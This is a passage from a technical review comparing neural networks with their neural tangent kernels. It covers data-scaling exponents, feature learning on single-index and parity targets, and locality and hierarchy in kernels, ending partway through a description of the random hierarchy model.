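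In an earlier experiment, Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2020) used the same odd-or-even labels on MNIST (*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*). They deliberately trained a network with 16 convolutional layers in the feature-learning regime. They compared it only with its empirical NTK, which left open whether the infinite-width kernel would have matched the network. The table gives the data exponent β for each model and, in brackets, how much more data is needed at that exponent to halve the error.

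| Task | Network | Empirical NTK | Infinite NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or horses (CIFAR-5m) | 0.307 (9.6×) | 0.185 (42×) | 0.213 (26×) |
| Odd or even house numbers (SVHN) | 0.28 (12×) | 0.19 (38×) | 0.22 (23×) |
| Odd or even handwritten digits (MNIST) | about 0.5 (4×) | about 0.3 (10×) | – |

The gap is similar on SVHN, which consists of real photographs. This suggests that the gap on CIFAR-5m does not arise just because its images come from a generative model, which might make them unusually easy for a neural network to learn. The network also outperformed the infinite NTK on small SVHN training sets, perhaps because the kernel is poorly suited to odd-or-even labels.

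The exponents depend somewhat on how one fits them. Vyas and colleagues used the formula

error(n) = A(1/n + α)^β

where the offset α lets the curve level off, because any given network has a limit to its accuracy. The exponent β therefore describes the slope before the curve starts to flatten. On the dog–horse task, the network's error was 15.0% with 500 images, 8.1% with 4,000 and 4.1% with 64,000. The first halving took about ten times the data, as β = 0.307 implies, but going from 8.1% to 4.1% took 16 times. A straight line through all eight measured errors has a slope of about 0.26.

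This weakens the case for extrapolating with an exponent of 0.307 but doesn't remove the gap. Allowing for an offset can only raise the fitted exponent, so a straight line through the infinite NTK's errors should have a slope of about 0.21 at most. The network's slope would still be steeper by about 0.05, so it would need 14 times the data to halve its error, compared with 26 times for the kernel. The measurements cover only a factor of 128 in n, too narrow a range to tell whether this advantage would last at a million images.

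### What happens as the network gets wider

The empirical NTK has a smaller exponent than the infinite NTK on both tasks where Vyas and colleagues measured them. Finite width alone therefore makes the kernel worse, probably because a finite network's gradients are only a random sample of the infinite network's. The network starts from this worse kernel but outperforms both kernels after training, so the changes during training must more than compensate for the effect of finite width.

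Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279 on the dog–horse task. Both are well above the infinite NTK's 0.213, so even the 1,024-channel network was far from the kernel limit. But in the matched set-up the gap must eventually close, so at some point extra width must make the network worse.

Vyas and colleagues looked for this point by fixing the training set at 4,000 images and varying only the width. As width increased, the empirical NTK's error fell steadily toward the infinite NTK's, while the network's error fell at first and then rose toward the same value. They saw the rise more clearly on SVHN, where training on only 1,000 images let them test networks with up to 4,096 channels.

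This is an exception to the common finding that wider networks generalize better. The kernel limit requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, which few practical networks have. But width alone doesn't determine whether a kernel prediction will work, since Simon and colleagues got good predictions on small, simple tasks at widths down to 20.

### Learning rate and other settings

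Vyas and colleagues repeated the dog–horse comparison with other training settings.

| Setting | Network β | Infinite NTK β |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.307 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| No early stopping (512 channels) | 0.292 | 0.219 |

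Random batches, momentum and early stopping make little difference. Numerical precision doesn't give the network an advantage either, since computing with more digits slightly lowered its error. Solving the kernel regression directly with the best ridge gave worse results than training the kernel models by gradient descent, so using gradient descent did not handicap the kernels.

The learning rate seriously complicates the comparison between the network and its kernels. At a thousandth of the original rate, the network's exponent falls to 0.204, between the values for its two kernels. This setting is also the closest to the theory, because the equation that leads to the NTK assumes very small steps. The learning rate has no effect on the trained network at infinite width, but larger steps seem to produce much of the advantage on this task at ordinary width, so a finite-width correction that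 still assumed tiny steps could miss it.

Vyas and colleagues leave open whether the advantage always vanishes at small learning rates. They tested only one width at this rate across different training set sizes, and lacked the resources to check whether even smaller rates would change the result. They could test smaller rates on an artificial task, where the inputs were 30 noisy values, each near 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two values before noise was added. As the learning rate fell, the network's error leveled off below that of both kernels. But this is weak evidence about photographs, because feature learning can help an unusual amount when the label depends on only two of 30 coordinates.

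### Kernels taken from trained networks

If the kernel's changes during training explain the network's advantage, then the after-kernel, computed from the trained network's gradients, should do as well as the network. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on n images, then fitted its after-kernel to n images, either the same ones or fresh ones. In both cases, the learning curve was very close to the network's. Paccolat and colleagues found the same on MNIST with fresh images, and on the largest training set the after-kernel did slightly better than the network. A kernel built only from the last hidden layer also did well, but generally not as well as the full after-kernel.

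This leaves open how much data the kernel needs to adapt. A network might learn good features from its first few thousand images and use the rest only to fit a fixed kernel. If so, one could train a network briefly, extract its kernel, and apply the standard learning-curve equations from then on.

Two experiments on the dog–horse task count against this. In one, Vyas and colleagues took the after-kernel from networks trained on more and more data, but always fitted it to 500 images. Its error was still falling when the network's training set reached 1,024,000 images. In the other, they took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and varied the number used to fit the kernel. The exponent was 0.103 for a kernel from 16,000 images and 0.097 for one from 64,000. Both are far below the network's 0.307 and also below the 0.185 of the kernel at initialization.

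A kernel shaped by thousands of labels already does well when fitted to a few hundred images, so its error curve starts low and has less room to fall. A good kernel can therefore have a small exponent. The kernel from 64,000 images had lower errors than the one from 16,000, despite its slightly smaller exponent. Because of this head start, comparing these exponents with the initial kernel's is not very informative.

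At each n, the network performs like a different kernel, one that has adapted to n images. Its learning curve is steeper than those of the fixed kernels and crosses them. So no single kernel's eigenvalues would give the exponent of the network's learning curve, even if the kernel came from a trained network.

The kernel also keeps changing during a single training run. With 64,000 images, the extracted kernel hardly improved for the first 140 batches, or about half a pass through the data, and the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the extracted kernel's error fell at a steady rate on logarithmic axes. Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes rapidly for a few passes and then slowly, but Vyas and colleagues attribute this apparent pattern to plotting on ordinary axes. Kernels taken after 10 and 32 passes still had smaller exponents than the network.

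A more recent study, *Spectral Reach*, measures which eigenvalues of the empirical NTK drive the fall in loss at each moment of training. Learning moves from the strong modes to the weak ones, and larger models get further into the weak modes. A fixed kernel also learns its strong modes first, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the network needs fewer examples than its kernel.

### Tasks where the kernel wins

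Vyas and colleagues claim only that some realistic tasks show a gap. They chose two-class problems to make the kernel calculations feasible, and left open which datasets and architectures behave similarly. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) explored this question in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* by keeping the images and changing the labels. They compared a fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet and the larger ResNet-18 with linearized versions of each, which learn with the empirical NTK.

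With ordinary labels that separated five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some of the networks did much better than their linearized versions. Most of this advantage appeared only on larger training sets, which is consistent with a difference in exponent, though Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not estimate any exponents. They suggest that a network can fit a small training set without its weights moving far from their initial values, so the linear approximation stays accurate. The weights did move further as the training set grew.

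They then took the eigenfunctions of the initial NTK on CIFAR-10 images and used the sign of each one as a label. The later eigenfunctions were harder for both kinds of model, but the kernels learned them far better. For the 400th eigenfunction, the linearized ResNet-18 reached 92.8% accuracy, the ordinary ResNet-18 64.7%, and a linear model built from the after-kernel 57.8%.

Feature learning causes this failure. During training, the kernel's alignment with the labels grows much more than its alignment with other functions, whether or not the labels suit the network. This lets the network fit the training set much faster than the linearized model can. On the eigenfunction task, the kernel overfitted to the training labels within a few passes, and kernels extracted later generalized worse and worse. On ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the same process greatly improved the accuracy of some networks.

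A trained network can beat its kernel even when the target aligns well with that kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked directions in the input space by how strongly the initial kernel aligns with a linear function along each of them, then trained convolutional networks to classify inputs by the sign of these functions. As in the experiments of Karkada and colleagues, alignment with the initial kernel predicted which targets the networks would find hard. But the networks clearly beat their linearized versions, so this alignment is a poor guide to whether feature learning will help.

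Training set size doesn't fully explain the differences between studies either. Göring and colleagues found similar slopes for a wide ResNet and its NTK on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 images. The dog–horse network's average slope falls from about 0.30 between 500 and 8,000 images to 0.23 between 8,000 and 64,000, whereas it should rise if networks gained more from data than their kernels only on larger sets. The two studies used different images, labels and architectures, and it is unclear which of these matters most.

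### Kernel regression on millions of images

Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own kernels, to test the NTK as a theory of that network. A different kernel might do better, and any kernel might behave differently with far more data. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on both points.

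The obstacle is computing time and memory. Computing the similarities between the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one GPU with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, but about 300 GPU hours with the kernel of the infinite-width version of Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional network. For five million images, the table of similarities fills about 100 terabytes. Adlam and colleagues split the work across many machines and solved the regression by conjugate gradients, which improves the solution step by step without inverting the table. Approximations that needed less computation gave noticeably higher errors.

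Adlam and colleagues trained three kernels on up to five million CIFAR-5m images. After a flatter start with 10 to 100 images, each kernel's error followed a power law over four to five orders of magnitude. Fixed kernels therefore keep improving with more data, and the researchers expect further gains beyond the sizes they tested.

The table shows the data exponents for squared error on new CIFAR-5m images. The last two columns give the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method misclassified after training on CIFAR-10. For these columns, Adlam and colleagues expanded the kernels' training set to 20 times its original size by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the images. The network figures come from earlier studies, which also used altered images.

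| Architecture | Kernel β | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.09 | 35.9% | 30.6% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 0.10 | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Convolutional, with pooling (Myrtle) | 0.13 | 8.8% | 4.0% |

These exponents show that a better architecture can steepen a kernel's curve without feature learning, so some of a network's exponent may come from structure that its kernel already has. They cannot be compared with the 0.213 from the dog–horse task, because they describe squared error on ten classes rather than the error rate on two. A kernel's exponent also depends on the test images. The Myrtle kernel's exponent drops from 0.13 to 0.12 on the original CIFAR-10 test set and to 0.09 on CIFAR-10.1, whose images differ more from the training data.

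The kernels still have higher error than the networks in every row, and the relative gap is largest for the best architecture, even though Adlam and colleagues had tuned that kernel. Training methods account for part of the gap. With a small learning rate and no weight penalty, the fully connected network had an error of 34.7%, close to its kernel's 35.9%, and the convolutional network without pooling had an error of 16.1%. These smaller gaps are consistent with Vyas and colleagues' learning-rate result, though here the weight penalty changed as well.

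The Myrtle kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-5m after training on 1.6 million images, and Adlam and colleagues list a ResNet-18 with 89.4%. These similar accuracies don't show that kernels learn as fast as networks, because the ResNet-18 may have trained on far fewer images. Its figure comes from *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020), in which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues introduced CIFAR-5m and trained networks on 50,000 images in some experiments and on a continuous supply of fresh images in others. If the ResNet-18 had only 50,000 images, the kernel needed 32 times as much data to match it.

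Kernels were more competitive on some other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for another modern network, all without data augmentation. On a benchmark for predicting which molecules are biologically active, a kernel derived from a simple graph network had an average precision of 0.265. Comparable graph networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method without extra data scored 0.301. Kernels also beat the best previously reported results on three of six tests of predicting how mutations affect a viral protein. Each of these comparisons uses a single training set size, so the networks could still gain more than the kernels from additional data.

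## Why can learned features beat a fixed kernel?

Learned features can beat a fixed kernel when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs many examples to learn such a target. A network can find the relevant directions and then only has to learn a function of a few variables. Finding them also takes data, and the amount depends on the target's shape and the training method. The network's advantage shrinks if the relevant directions already carry most of the variation in the inputs.

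### A cubic function of one direction

The simplest case is the *single-index model*, in which the label is y = g(z) with z = θ · x, where θ is an unknown unit vector and g is called the link function. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in 100 dimensions, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1, and g(z) = z³ − 3z, the third Hermite polynomial. Since z is almost Gaussian, the label is almost uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of the inputs.

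A rotation-invariant kernel, such as the NTK or NNGP of a fully connected network, gives all degree-3 functions on the sphere the same eigenvalue. There are 171,600 independent functions of this kind here, and the kernel has to learn all of them equally well.

By the budget rule of Simon and colleagues, the kernel therefore learns on average at most n/171,600 of the cubic from n examples. With 10,000 examples that is under 6%, which leaves a squared error of at least 89% of the target's mean square. Reducing the error to 50% requires at least 50,000 examples, and reducing it to 1% requires at least 154,000. These limits hold for every rotation-invariant kernel and every ridge.

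If θ were known, the problem would be one-dimensional, and four noiseless examples would determine a cubic in z. The direction θ has 100 coordinates, so identifying it takes on the order of 100 examples. The kernel therefore uses most of its examples to learn cubics unrelated to the target.

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a rigorous counterpart to the staircase that Bordelon and colleagues derived for such kernels. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, these kernels can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) shows that they are also restricted to low-degree polynomials under a wide range of other input distributions.

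### How a network finds the direction

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) works out how many examples it takes to find θ by training a single neuron. The neuron computes g(w · x), where g is the correct link function and the weight vector w has length 1. Training is *one-pass*, so each gradient step uses a new example. The inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

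The amount of training required depends on the *information exponent* k, the lowest degree above zero in the Hermite expansion of g. For z³ − 3z, k is 3. For z³, k is 1, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z has the linear term 3z. The argument for k ≥ 3 goes roughly as follows.

1. Let m = w · θ be the overlap between the neuron's direction and the right one. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions.
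2. Averaged over all inputs, the loss is a constant minus a sum of terms proportional to m^j, one for each degree j in g. Near m = 0 the lowest degree dominates, so the gradient pulls w toward θ with a strength proportional to m^(k−1). At m = 0.1 and k = 3, that is a hundredth of its strength at m = 1.
3. Each step moves m by about (s/d)·m^(k−1) in the right direction, where s is the step size, and adds random noise of about s/d. Over n steps the noise grows to about s√n/d. It must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, so s can be at most about √(d/n).
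4. At this step size, the pull adds about √(n/d)·d^(−(k−1)/2) to the overlap over n steps. For this to match the initial overlap, n must be about d^(k−1).

The pull gets stronger as the overlap grows, so growth accelerates. The search takes about d examples for k = 1 and about d log d for k = 2. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these thresholds are sharp up to logarithmic factors, and *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) shows that the information exponent also governs ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't fix the length of w.

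After the search, the neuron needs only about d more examples to align with θ, whatever the link function. When k is 2 or more, the search therefore uses nearly all the data. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues gave the neuron 90 million examples to learn z³ − 3z from a random start, and it used almost all of them before the overlap became substantial. When it started from an overlap of 0.5, it converged quickly.

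The table compares this cost with that of a rotation-invariant kernel, leaving out constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithmic factors.

| Link function | Lowest degree (k) | Highest degree | One-pass gradient descent | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | d | d |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 2 | d log d | d² |
| z³ | 1 | 3 | d | d³ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 3 | d² | d³ |

The number of training examples needed depends on the target's lowest degree for the network and on its highest degree for the kernel. A kernel quickly learns the linear part of z³, which accounts for 60% of the function's mean square, but this doesn't help it learn the rest. The neuron uses the linear part to find θ, and then needs few additional examples to learn the cubic part.

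The analysis makes learning easier for the network by assuming the correct link function. A linear neuron fitted to z² − 1 has no average gradient toward the relevant direction, so its weights move at random. Real networks avoid this problem by having many neurons with differently shaped responses.

### Seeing the same examples twice

Practitioners usually train on each example many times, which can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) trained a neuron on the cubic Hermite polynomial in 5,000 dimensions, using the same 15,000 examples at every step. After two steps, the neuron's weights clearly overlapped with θ, whereas a neuron given fresh examples at each step learned nothing.

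*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) explains why using a neuron whose weights start at zero. The first step on an example (x, y) adds a multiple of y·x to the weights. The neuron's response to x then depends on y, so the gradient of a second step on the same example contains y multiplied by a nonlinear function of y. The neuron is in effect training on a transformed label. A second step on a new example doesn't transform the label this way, because that label has not yet influenced the weights.

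The cubic y = z³ − 3z shows why transforming the label helps. The average of y·z is zero, so the label carries no linear information about θ. But the average of y³·z is 324. If the transformation contains a cubic term, training pulls the neuron toward θ with a strength that doesn't vanish at small overlaps, as if k were 1.

The *generative exponent*, which *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced, is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a polynomial g has a generative exponent of 2 if it is even (g(z) = g(−z)) and 1 otherwise. An even function stays even under any transformation of the label, so no transformation can produce a linear term. Non-polynomial functions can have larger generative exponents. For example, *Can Neural Networks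 Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives an exponent of 4 for z²·exp(−z²).

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn any single-index polynomial from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof applies to a network with specially chosen neurons whose layers are trained one after the other. In an experiment with a standard ReLU network of 1,024 neurons, repeated steps on one batch also gave a low test error on the cubic with roughly d examples. One-pass training failed to find the direction even with far more examples.

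Changing the loss can also help. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) reduces the number of examples needed from order d^(k−1) to order d^(k/2) by averaging the loss over nearby weights. For z³ − 3z in 100 dimensions, the estimates are 10,000 examples for one-pass training, 1,000 with smoothing and 100 with reused data. These are only orders of magnitude, since the theory doesn't specify the constants.

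Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* that using each example twice is equivalent to one-pass training with a modified loss. They looked for a further benefit in even functions, where transforming the label doesn't remove the log d factor in the number of examples needed. For a quadratic link function cut off at large values, training on the full dataset at every step needed only about d examples, compared with d log d for one-pass training. Without the cutoff, full-batch training with the same loss had no such advantage.

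*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) also finds that gradient descent benefits from label transformations only at suitable learning rates. At other rates, the information exponent determines how much data it needs. Vyas and colleagues found that a very low learning rate removed their network's advantage over its kernels, though the cause may be different for images. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can make efficient algorithms need far more data than the theoretical minimum, even for otherwise easy targets.

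Feature learners also outperform kernels when a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that a kernel-based learner needs about d^k such examples to recover the degree-k part of the target, while a learner with adapted features needs about d examples to recover all the parts together.

### Parity functions

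In a *sparse parity* problem, the inputs are d random values of 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Parity is the extreme case of a target for which finding only some of the relevant inputs doesn't improve predictions. Even finding k − 1 of them doesn't help, because the product of any other set of inputs is uncorrelated with the label.

If three of 50 inputs are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Each noiseless example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples almost always identify the right one. But a rotation-invariant kernel gives the products of all 19,600 sets the same eigenvalue, so by the budget rule it needs at least 9,800 examples to reduce the squared error to a quarter.

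Networks need fewer examples than the kernel, but in one-pass training they still need far more than 25. According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), earlier work showed that gradient descent can learn parities of k inputs from about d^(k−1) examples, and parities of two inputs from about d. This is about a factor of d fewer than the kernel needs. The remaining difficulty is mainly computational, because algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, need on the order of d^k queries. Gaussian elimination avoids this by solving for the relevant inputs directly, but it works only without label noise.

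In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 inputs, of which two to four were relevant. At a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of trials. The error usually stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

The networks made progress before their error fell, rather than just searching at random until they got lucky. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant inputs from the start. Training gradually amplifies this difference, but the error doesn't fall until the relevant weights are large. Consistent with this, none of a million runs succeeded much earlier than usual, and the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, not on the order of the examples. Some of the networks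 were so small that no fixed kernel of the same size could represent all sparse parities well, which means they must have learned features.

A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing. The measured curve also depends on training time. On small fixed training sets, some networks fitted the examples long before they learned the parity.

### When the inputs already favour the right directions

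The results above assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* to explain why kernels still do well on some image datasets. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d directions. The inputs have variance r² along these informative directions and variance 1 along the others.

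They proved that a rotation-invariant kernel then behaves as if the inputs had an effective dimension of

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

and that it needs about d_eff^ℓ examples to learn the degree-ℓ part of the target. In the formula of Karkada and colleagues, a kernel's eigenvalue for a cubic along one direction is proportional to the cube of the variance in that direction. Doubling the variance thus makes this eigenvalue eight times as large, without any feature learning. The table uses the dimensions from one of Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16.

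| Variance r² of the informative directions | Effective dimension | Order of examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | 2 million |
| 64 | 16 | 4,000 |

At r² = 64, the kernel does about as well as it would if the relevant directions were known in advance. In the simulations, the kernel's errors for different values of r² fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against log n / log d_eff, which supports the formula. A two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units had much lower errors than the kernel. Its error also increased as r² fell, but more slowly than the kernel's. The theory doesn't explain the network's performance, because its result for networks establishes only that a network with low error exists, not how many examples gradient descent needs to find it.

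Photographs vary mostly at low spatial frequencies, in broad patches of light and dark, and their labels also depend mostly on these frequencies. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether this is why kernels do well on images. They added high-frequency noise to the training and test images of Fashion-MNIST, which makes the variance more equal across directions. On clean images, a two-layer network and its kernel had similar accuracies. Both became less accurate as noise was added, but the kernel's accuracy fell much faster. In a similar test with greyscale images of airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10, the network's lead grew from 0.6 percentage points to 4.5.

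In a second experiment, they kept the high frequencies and replaced the lowest ones with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The inputs still varied as much at those frequencies, but the variation was unrelated to the labels. On CIFAR-10, they compared a five-layer convolutional network with its NTK.

| Images | Network accuracy | NTK accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 77.6% |
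| Lowest 1.5% of frequencies replaced by noise | 84.7% | 58.2% |

The kernel lost 19 percentage points of accuracy and the network lost 3. The network could evidently learn to rely on weaker parts of the image, while the kernel's strongest modes still followed the noise. These experiments support the explanation well, but they compare accuracies at a fixed number of training images, so they don't show whether the noise also changed the learning-curve exponents.

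### From a lower threshold to a steeper curve

Feature learning can reduce the number of examples needed to learn one feature without increasing the data exponent β. If the target is a single polynomial such as z³ − 3z, the error stays high until the number of examples n reaches a threshold, then drops. Feature learning can lower this threshold from about d³ to about d, but neither curve is a power law over a wide range of n.

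A power law can arise when a dataset contains many parts with different thresholds. If feature learning divides every threshold by ten, the whole curve moves to the left and β stays the same. To increase β, feature learning has to help more with the parts that need the most data. For example, if the network needs only N^(2/3) examples to learn each part that the kernel learns from N, β rises by half, say from 0.3 to 0.45. Halving the error then takes about 5 times as much data instead of 10 times.

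Results for single features don't determine which of these happens. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) shows that a sum of many functions, each depending on a different direction, can be harder to learn than one such function.

Paccolat and colleagues found a simple case in which feature learning does increase β. In their *stripe model*, the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, with d fixed as n grows. The label is −1 between two parallel planes and 1 outside them, and depends only on the coordinate x₁. Because the labels change abruptly at the planes, the target contains polynomials of every degree, and the error falls as a power law instead of dropping at one threshold.

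They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and used the output scale to make training lazy or rich. With a very small scale, the weights must grow a lot before the network fits the labels, and this growth shapes the features:

1. The labels pull the weights on x₁ consistently in one direction, so these weights grow exponentially.
2. For the other coordinates, the pulls would cancel with unlimited data. With n examples, they leave a random remainder of relative size 1/√n.
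3. The weights on the other coordinates therefore end up smaller by a factor of about √n. For the network, this is like shrinking the data by √n in every direction except x₁.

The benefit of such a compression follows from *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants* (Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart, 2020), which studies support vector machines whose kernel depends only on the distance between inputs. For a kernel with a cusp like the NTK's, the error on the stripe model has exponent d/(3d − 2). Shrinking the uninformative directions by a factor Λ multiplies the error by Λ^(−2(d−1)/(3d−2)). Setting Λ = √n gives

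lazy β = d/(3d − 2)

feature-learning β = (2d − 1)/(3d − 2)

They also derived exponents for targets with more than one informative direction and tested them on a cylinder in three dimensions, where the label depends on the distance from an axis.

| Task | Lazy β | Feature-learning β | Error left after 10× data, lazy | Error left after 10× data, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe, d = 5 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 41% | 20% |
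| Stripe, d = 10 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 44% | 21% |
| Cylinder, d = 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 37% | 32% |

The measured learning curves were consistent with all six exponents, and the compression grew as √n. The derivation assumes that compression is the main effect of feature learning. To test this assumption, Paccolat and colleagues shrank the uninformative coordinates of the stripe data by the measured factor and trained a network in the lazy regime. The resulting learning curve was close to the feature-learning network's.

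The exponent increases because the compression improves with n. Shrinking the uninformative directions by the same factor at every n would lower the curve without making it steeper. The compression's dependence on n fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that a network performs like a different kernel at each n.

The lazy exponent in the stripe model never falls below 1/3, however large d is. For regression, Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart found a much smaller kernel exponent of about 1/d, which didn't improve when the target depended on fewer directions. The potential gain from feature learning could therefore depend on the type of task as well as on the number of irrelevant directions.

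Some evidence suggests that compression also occurs when networks train on real images. Before the convolutional network was trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, the ten strongest modes of its kernel contained little information about the labels. After training, most of the labels' projection onto the ten strongest modes lay on the first, as in the stripe model. This doesn't prove that compression caused the larger exponent on MNIST. Images also have irrelevant variations, such as small deformations, that don't correspond to fixed directions in pixel space.

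The relevant directions can also differ between kinds of input. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) considers data from several clusters, where the label depends on a different small set of directions in each cluster. Together these sets may span most of the input space, so few directions are irrelevant everywhere. Compressing the same directions for all inputs then helps little, but different neurons can still specialize in different clusters.

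## What happens when the data are built from parts within parts?

A deep network can learn data of this kind from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel, but only some of this advantage comes from feature learning. Some comes from locality, meaning that neighbouring pixels or words combine into parts. A kernel can have locality built in, and then its data exponent β no longer depends on the full size of the input. The rest comes from hierarchy, meaning that parts combine into larger parts. In the best-studied synthetic example, networks learn the hierarchy but kernels don't, even with the right architecture. A related theory predicts the exponents of small language models from statistics of text, but its tests did not include a kernel.

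Images and text plausibly have both properties. A picture of a person contains a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. A sentence consists of phrases, which consist of words. Targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space lack this structure. One hidden layer is enough to learn them, so studying them can't explain why depth helps.

### Locality in a kernel

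Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, isolated the effect of locality by using only kernels. Their target is a sum of functions that each depend on t neighbouring coordinates of a d-dimensional input. The kernel is a similar sum that compares two inputs patch by patch, with s neighbouring coordinates in each patch. The NTK of a convolutional network with one hidden layer and filters of size s has this form. They drew the targets from a Gaussian process with smoothness α. If α is above 2, a typical target has at least one derivative.

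Suppose that the ridge is zero, the kernel's patches are at least as large as the target's, and the target is not too smooth for the kernel. Then

β = α/s

This is Spigler and colleagues' result with the patch size s replacing the input dimension d, because each of the kernel's waves now varies within a single patch.

When α = 1 and each example has 1,000 inputs, training on ten times as much data reduces the error to 46% of its previous value for patches of three inputs and to 79% for patches of ten. For a single patch that covers the whole input, as in a fully connected network, the error falls only to 99.8%.

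The target's patch size t doesn't appear in the formula either. If the target uses groups of three inputs and the kernel uses patches of ten, β is still α/10, because the kernel can't adapt to the inputs that matter within each patch. If the kernel's patches are smaller than the target's, the kernel can't represent the target and the error stops falling.

The derivation uses the non-rigorous learning-curve equations, but it agreed with simulations on nine or so inputs, even with only 100 to 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, kernels with smaller patches also had steeper learning curves. Favero and colleagues then removed weight sharing, the rule that a convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere. The kernel needed more data by a factor equal to the number of patches, but β stayed the same, so weight sharing changes only the height of the curve.

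A kernel with one layer of patches works well only if someone chooses a suitable patch size in advance. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, showed that a deep convolutional kernel relaxes this requirement. Each layer combines neighbouring groups from the layer below, so some eigenfunctions depend on one small patch and others on the whole input. Those that depend on a few neighbours have much larger eigenvalues, so the kernel learns them first. For a target with one derivative and inputs with 128 effective dimensions, the zero-ridge formula gives β ≈ 0.40 if the target depends on a four-dimensional group of neighbours, and 0.016 if it depends on the whole input. This advantage does not extend to targets that depend on a few inputs far from one another.

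Locality helps kernels on photographs. In experiments by Adlam and colleagues, a convolutional architecture nearly halved the kernel's error on CIFAR-10. According to *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021), convolutional kernels with two or three layers are competitive on the same dataset with much deeper ones such as Myrtle.

A hierarchical architecture does not by itself let a kernel learn hierarchical targets. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that when the target is generated by an infinitely wide convolutional network with random weights, no method can achieve a learning-curve exponent above 3/d, where d is the effective input dimension. This limit applies even to the kernel matched to that network. The target functions are built from parts within parts, but they are too varied to learn from realistic amounts of data. The corresponding NNGP is therefore a poor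 model of real images, which networks do learn from such amounts.

### The random hierarchy model

A more restrictive kind of hierarchy makes learning feasible. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the *random hierarchy model*, a classification task that uses a simple grammar to generate each input from its label.

1. Pick one of n_c classes.
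2. Replace the class with a group of s high-level features, such as "face" and "body". Each class has m rules for doing this, each producing a different group, and the model picks one at random. The m groups are *synonyms*, because all of them mean the same class.
3. Replace each high-level feature with a group of s features from the level below. Each feature has m rules of its own, and so m synonyms.
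4. Continue until the model has used L levels of rules. The result is a sequence of d = s^L low-level features.

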